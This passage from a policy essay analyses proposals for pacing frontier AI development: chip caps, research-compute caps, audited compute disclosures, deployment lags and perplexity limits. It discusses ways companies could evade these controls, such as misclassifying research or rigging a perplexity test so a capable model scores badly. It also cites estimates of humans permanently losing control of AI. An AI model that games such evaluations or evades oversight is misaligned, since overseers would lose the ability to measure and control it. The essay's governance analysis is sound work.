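A company at its limit could set up a subsidiary and claim a second allowance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have dealt with this for a long time. Banking law, for example, has a test for whether companies are under common control, and labour law has one for whether several firms are really one business. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be fairly obvious. The Diffusion Rule took the same approach to companies from prohibited countries, based on where the ultimate parent had its headquarters.

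Moving abroad is harder to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes export controls as the most developed way to enforce limits on AI hardware, but buyers have evaded them by shipping chips through third countries, and they can also use chips abroad remotely. In November, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reported on new American rules meant to stop China from gaining access through overseas data centres.

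A cap on use would apply to an American company wherever it rented chips, but the regulator would need foreign cloud providers to share their records. A rival based in a country without a cap could keep growing. To address this, the MIRI draft would bar chip sales to countries outside the agreement, and it suggests that members could also stop those countries from renting chips remotely. Barnett adds that governments expecting a restriction may stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

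Equal caps also give companies a reason to work together. If the five developers divided up their experiments and shared all the results, each would benefit from the work of 2.5 million chips, more than OpenAI used before the cap. A law could treat a joint laboratory as one organisation with one allowance, but informal exchanges between researchers would be much harder to count. If the companies published their results, smaller rivals would also benefit, which would narrow the gap the cap was meant to address.

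### Better hardware

A limit on the number of physical chips would allow more computing power every time Nvidia released a faster chip. Counting H100-equivalents avoids most of this problem, because a chip that is twice as fast counts twice as much toward the limit. The unit still doesn't capture gains in memory and networking, though the MIRI draft's separate memory limit partly addresses this.

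Better methods would also let companies do more with the same chip allowance. The MIRI draft assumes a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep companies' capabilities constant, but an unchanged cap would still keep their holdings equal. A regulator who mainly wants to narrow the gap between companies can therefore leave the cap unchanged for much longer than one who wants to stop progress.

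### What equal holdings would leave unequal

Companies with the same number of chips could run the same number of experiments and AI researchers if they devoted the same share of them to research. They would still differ in what they know and whom they employ. The cap could make some of these differences last longer, because a company that is behind could no longer compensate by buying more chips.

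Suppose one of the five has an unreleased model that makes its researchers 1.8 times as productive, the speed-up in METR's pilot. Under Greenblatt's formula, a rival without the model would need about a million chips to keep up, twice the legal limit. The rival might catch up by learning the leader's methods, but these are among a company's most closely guarded secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company's handling of such algorithmic secrets may need separate oversight, partly because a foreign government that stole one could use it to build very powerful models.

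Existing models would also remain usable under the cap. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company that trained an unusually strong model before the law took effect could keep using it and train successors on its answers.

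Companies with equal chip holdings can still have different amounts of research compute. If two companies each have 500,000 chips, and one uses 90% of them for research while the other uses 10%, the first has nine times as much research compute. With equal staff, its research would be about 2.7 times as fast. Google and Meta, which have other income, could more easily afford to use most of their chips for research than OpenAI or Anthropic could.

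## Caps on research compute

Since equal chip holdings don't guarantee equal research, some proposals limit research directly. A research-compute cap limits how much computing a company may use to make AI more capable, but not how much it uses for other work, such as serving customers. The limit can be a share of the company's computing, such as 15%, or an absolute amount, such as 10^26 FLOP a month. Both kinds slow the largest companies, but only an absolute limit narrows their lead over smaller rivals.

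### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, described four ways to "pace the frontier". The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies would have to use all their computing to serve customers. The second would set minimum shares of computing for two uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The third would let companies use only older models in their research. The fourth would limit risk directly, and independent assessors would check that a company's work carried, say, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

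Because the results are published, auditors don't have to judge whether each project is really about safety. A company that used its safety share to look for better training methods would bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were working. However, companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and experiments on older systems may be less useful.

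A 25% minimum would be much more than companies now devote to safety. Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research compute on safety during one week in July. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety researchers 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

In November, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler rule with a single cap, under which a company could use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on more lasting rules.

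Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research before the cap. If its total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, then 15% of the larger total will equal the old 64% after

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.05 years.

From then on, the company's research compute stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap. If total compute only tripled each year, the lag would be about 16 months. This illustration leaves out a lot, including how better models speed up research. For its August proposal, the AI Futures Project used a detailed simulation called the AI Futures Model. It assumed that published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the 5% left for capabilities research would be equivalent to 10%.

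The AI Futures Project also points out that any constant share adds most of the extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models could help with safety research.

### What a share cap does to the gap

Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute leaves it with 23% of its former research compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, with its exponent of 0.45 for compute, research by the same staff would run at

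(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

of its former speed, or about half. If AI systems did all the research, the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers the company could run. In the version of the formula without duplication, research would then fall to 23% of its former speed.

But the cap would slow every company by the same factor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI had about 0.62 million. A 15% cap would leave them about 261,000 and 93,000 for research, so OpenAI would keep its 2.8-to-1 advantage in research compute and still do research faster.

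An absolute cap gives a different result. At 35% utilisation, one H100 performs about 9 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so a budget of 10^26 FLOP a month is roughly the output of 110,000 chips. The table compares the two kinds of cap, assuming that all three companies would otherwise spend 64% of their compute on research. That figure is Dean and Larsen's example, not a measurement of any company. The small company is hypothetical.

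| Chips used for research, in H100-equivalents | No cap | 15% share cap | Cap of 10^26 FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (1.74 million chips) | 1,114,000 | 261,000 | 110,000 |
| SpaceXAI (0.62 million) | 397,000 | 93,000 | 110,000 |
| Small company (10,000) | 6,400 | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| OpenAI's advantage over SpaceXAI | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | none |
| OpenAI's advantage over the small company | 174 times | 174 times | 17 times |

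Under the absolute cap, OpenAI's research would slow to about 35% of its former speed and SpaceXAI's to 56%, while the small company's would not slow at all. A share cap on every company would halve the small company's speed too, although it has little chance of reaching the frontier first. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain size, which would bring small companies somewhat closer to the leaders but would not change the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

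The difference between the two caps grows with time. If OpenAI's holdings quadrupled in the year after a 15% cap began, it could use about 1.04 million chips for research, nearly as many as before the cap. The budget of 10^26 FLOP a month would stay the same. A company that has reached an absolute budget therefore has no reason to buy more chips for research, whereas under the share cap, every hundred extra chips allow it to use fifteen more for research.

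*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so progress would eventually come close to a halt if research compute stopped growing. The model assumes that experiment compute produces new methods, which the paper acknowledges others dispute. If AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, progress would continue even with fixed research compute.

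An absolute budget also limits run size, though loosely. A company with a budget of 10^26 FLOP a month could do ten full-size runs a month under a per-run cap of 10^25 FLOP if it did no other research. Without a per-run cap, a single run of 10^27 FLOP would use ten months' budget.

Like a run cap, an absolute budget goes out of date as methods improve. The largest companies would lose the most under it and would presumably oppose it the hardest. A share cap would keep the companies' ranking the same, which probably makes agreement easier. A law could combine the two by applying whichever limit is lower, which would leave OpenAI with 110,000 research chips and SpaceXAI with 93,000.

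A share cap also has to define the total it applies to. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 1.58 million of them. A 15 per cent cap would allow 237,000 chips if it applied to DeepMind's part. If it applied to everything Google owns, including the chips it rents to other companies, it would allow about 747,000, or almost half of DeepMind's chips. An absolute budget avoids this question because it doesn't depend on the company's total.

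Foreign competition is another problem for either kind of cap. If a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and only the American company has to obey a 15% cap, it would have about 0.8 times as much research compute as the Chinese one. An absolute budget of 10^26 FLOP a month would put it much further behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in capability is four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods and would have less to copy. On that view, the United States could keep a cap for a limited period without losing its lead, and speed up again if China came close.

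### Logging, classification, disclosure and audit

Regulators can roughly count chips from the outside, but they can't see whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to test a new training method. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step system of "verified compute allocation disclosures."

The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). For a research job, the log also records who is responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the material later goes into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

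Next, the company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the jobs into categories. AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest. Chips that are broken, switched off, held as spares or not yet in service count as idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented companies, one that is pacing and one that is not.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
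|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap would limit the sum of the first two rows. That sum falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

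In the third step, the company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It also explains its methods, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It includes short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would contain at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If the true figure was a fiftieth, the chance would be about 45% for a single sample, but it would rise quickly over a year of fortnightly samples. Readers would still have to recognise from a short description that a project was misclassified.

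An independent auditor then verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where a false statement has legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's frontier AI law already requires, and later use financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect the legal risk to make chief executives check their companies' figures much more carefully, since some errors could come from staff acting without the leadership's knowledge.

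Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to understate its research compute. They estimate that with further measures, auditors using their proposed system could keep the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to understate. If that means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That is 40% more research compute than the cap allows, and by Greenblatt's formula it would make research about 16% faster. The cap would still have most of its effect, but the error would matter between two otherwise evenly matched companies.

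Errors can arise when a company puts research in the wrong category or does some of it on computers that its records don't cover. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any rule for slowing AI has to deal with both problems, even one that doesn't mention compute. If companies need approval for large training runs, for example, someone has to confirm that none are taking place on chips the auditors can't see.

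Governments could also enforce a less complete version. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could start by auditing the jobs that use the most compute to see whether they are capabilities research. Inspectors would catch full-size tests of new methods much more reliably than they would catch small experiments. IFP recommends that the US government help build a data centre in which outsiders can verify all the computing, and that government agencies fund research into verification methods.

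### What counts as capabilities research

A cap's effectiveness depends on how it defines the work it limits. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, any compute that helps make models more capable counts toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. They admit that it's hard to define exactly which compute counts.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) make a more detailed attempt in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that meets three conditions. Restricting the listed activities must substantially slow AI progress, it must still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given project. The simplest definition that meets all three conditions includes everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield start with that definition and add exceptions, mainly for serving outside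 users, "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development. The exceptions let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and they let the public see what current models can do. Westover and Sheffield would drop the safety or product exceptions if auditors found them too hard to apply.

The definition is meant to err toward counting some harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up AI progress. It isn't expected to track the true effect of each project, and activities that use very little compute are not a major concern.

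Safety work that also improves models is probably the most common hard case. Suppose a team finds a way to train a model to follow instructions more faithfully. The model is then less likely to do something its users did not want, and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this project is capabilities research, and it seems too broad for Westover and Sheffield's exception for narrow safety work. A study that only measures how often an existing model deceives its users would more plausibly qualify.

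Counting the mixed project against the company's 15% is the cautious choice, but the project then competes with ordinary capabilities research for compute. A company might therefore drop safety work that depends on changing how it trains its best models, and this could be some of the most valuable safety work. The AI Futures Project's August scheme would instead let the company do the project within its safety share, as long as it publishes the results.

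Product tuning raises a similar problem. Tuning a model to answer a bank's customers in the bank's style should do little for AI research. Training a model to write better software is also product development, since programmers are among the biggest buyers of AI, but the same model can write the code for the company's own experiments. The coding work should go under capabilities, on Westover and Sheffield's principle of counting doubtful cases. A company that sells mostly coding tools would therefore use up its allowance faster than one that sells chatbots for shops, even if neither thought of its work as research.

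Customer data is harder to classify when the compute is used. Compute used to help a customer counts as customer work, but if the company later trains on the conversation, the same compute has also produced training data. Dean and Larsen would then move it into the capabilities total, even if the company paraphrased the text first. A company that used 13% of its compute for research could then train on customer work that had taken at most another 2%. But the company may decide to use a conversation months later, after it has published the figures for that fortnight. The log records which customer work feeds into training, so an auditor could correct the earlier total, but the company may already have used its whole allowance for that period.

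Research that uses very little compute is a different kind of hard case. Westover and Sheffield are right that misclassifying it barely changes a company's compute total, but no realistic research cap would prevent it, however well auditors classified it. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took this little compute. A cap can still reduce the number of ideas a company tests at larger scale.

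### Delays on using new models

Other proposals restrict the AI systems that do the research rather than research compute. A deployment lag requires a company to wait some months before using a new model in its own AI research. A freeze bans models above a fixed capability level from that work.

In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested a lag of about nine months. It expected progress under the lag to be faster at first than under its minimum shares for customers and safety, but slower later, when AI would be doing more of the research. People outside the company might also get to use each model before that model started building its successor. If AI did not speed up research much, the lag would have little effect, so sceptics of an intelligence explosion have less reason to oppose it.

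Shorter delays seem to achieve much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and Dean and Larsen's one-year estimate likewise depends on their own assumptions.

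In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine them, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run. They think the difference is small enough that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

A lag affects the gap between companies differently. The owner of a million chips could still run as many experiments as before, but could lose the benefit of a secret model. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their research. Brinton found an average gap of about five points between Anthropic's internal and public models from February to September 2026, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under this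 rule, Anthropic's researchers would have had to work with models that their rivals could also buy. If a private model gave a company the advantage seen in METR's pilot, losing it would slow the company's research by a factor of about 1.4. The main remaining differences between companies would then be how well they use experiments and how many chips they hold.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the quality of the models that companies train, as measured by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a common limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

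A perplexity limit has an advantage over a per-run cap, which a regulator has to keep lowering as methods improve. A company with a better pre-training method reaches the perplexity limit with less compute.

Pachocki lists four difficulties with a perplexity limit. Companies use different data and ways of dividing text, which makes their scores hard to compare. A perplexity score doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do. The limit also ignores progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

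In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but consider it weaker than other ways of slowing AI. They think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set for all companies. They are more worried that a company could make a capable model score badly on it. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, even if it is extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that today's pre-trained models could become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

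Under a perplexity limit, a large chip owner can still do almost everything, including experiments, reinforcement learning and automated research. It can also accumulate better pre-training methods that it isn't yet allowed to use, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". If the limit ended, the company could apply these methods all at once, and in the meantime someone might steal them. A per-run cap creates the same problem with methods that help only in larger runs.

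Research caps would create an overhang too, in compute. A company limited to using 15% of its compute for research would still have the chips it previously used for research, and could switch them back within days. Going from 15% to 64% would multiply its research compute by 4.3 and roughly double its research speed with the same staff. However, it would not have a hidden store of finished methods.

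### Who should give up the compute

Dean and Larsen's cap takes compute from capabilities research and gives much of it to customers. Gan asks whether capabilities research is the right source of compute for more safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, describes this period as running from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task.

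In Gan's baseline, one company spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. The baseline assumes that, at full speed, the period takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed to 71% of its previous level. The exponent of 0.5 is close to Greenblatt's 0.45.

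Moving compute from customers to safety leaves the pace of capabilities research unchanged. Moving it from capabilities research to safety slows that research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. Customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become free once the research is finished.

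In the baseline, Gan finds that the extra compute for safety should come from customers. If the company shifts it, with more of the shift early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%. Shifting compute early helps more because safety knowledge reduces every later risk, and because customers get less value from compute while the models are still weak.

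Customers are the better source of compute only if they would get more than 63.5% of it once the takeoff period ended. Below that, finishing early is worth less to them, and capabilities research should contribute. Capabilities research should also contribute if it already takes up more than about 64% of the company's compute, because cutting a very large share causes less delay. Gan notes that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, the model implies that compute should come from capabilities research, as it does under a research cap. Dean and Larsen's example, at 64%, is almost exactly at the threshold.

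Gan's model includes only one company and represents its rivals as a maximum delay of 12 months, so it doesn't show who would gain a lead. It also treats the company's choice as a matter of everyone's safety. A real company might prefer to take safety compute from customers out of self-interest, because this keeps its capabilities research going at full speed.

### The debate in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies were openly discussing whether to slow down. In July, more than a thousand of their employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common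 (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI-driven research and a way to pace the frontier. The legislation would also include risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect companies from being sued.

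Tadepalli argues that rules on research compute in particular would work well, since extra research compute probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Governments and companies had taken milder steps. The White House had issued an accord on superintelligence that encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, and had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic had let evaluators in and adopted its 14-day wait.

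Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes support for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as a "fragile consensus" that changes from week to week. Leicht blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed meaning for "pacing". A supporter may mean a two-week wait before using a new model or a 77% cut in research compute. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then.
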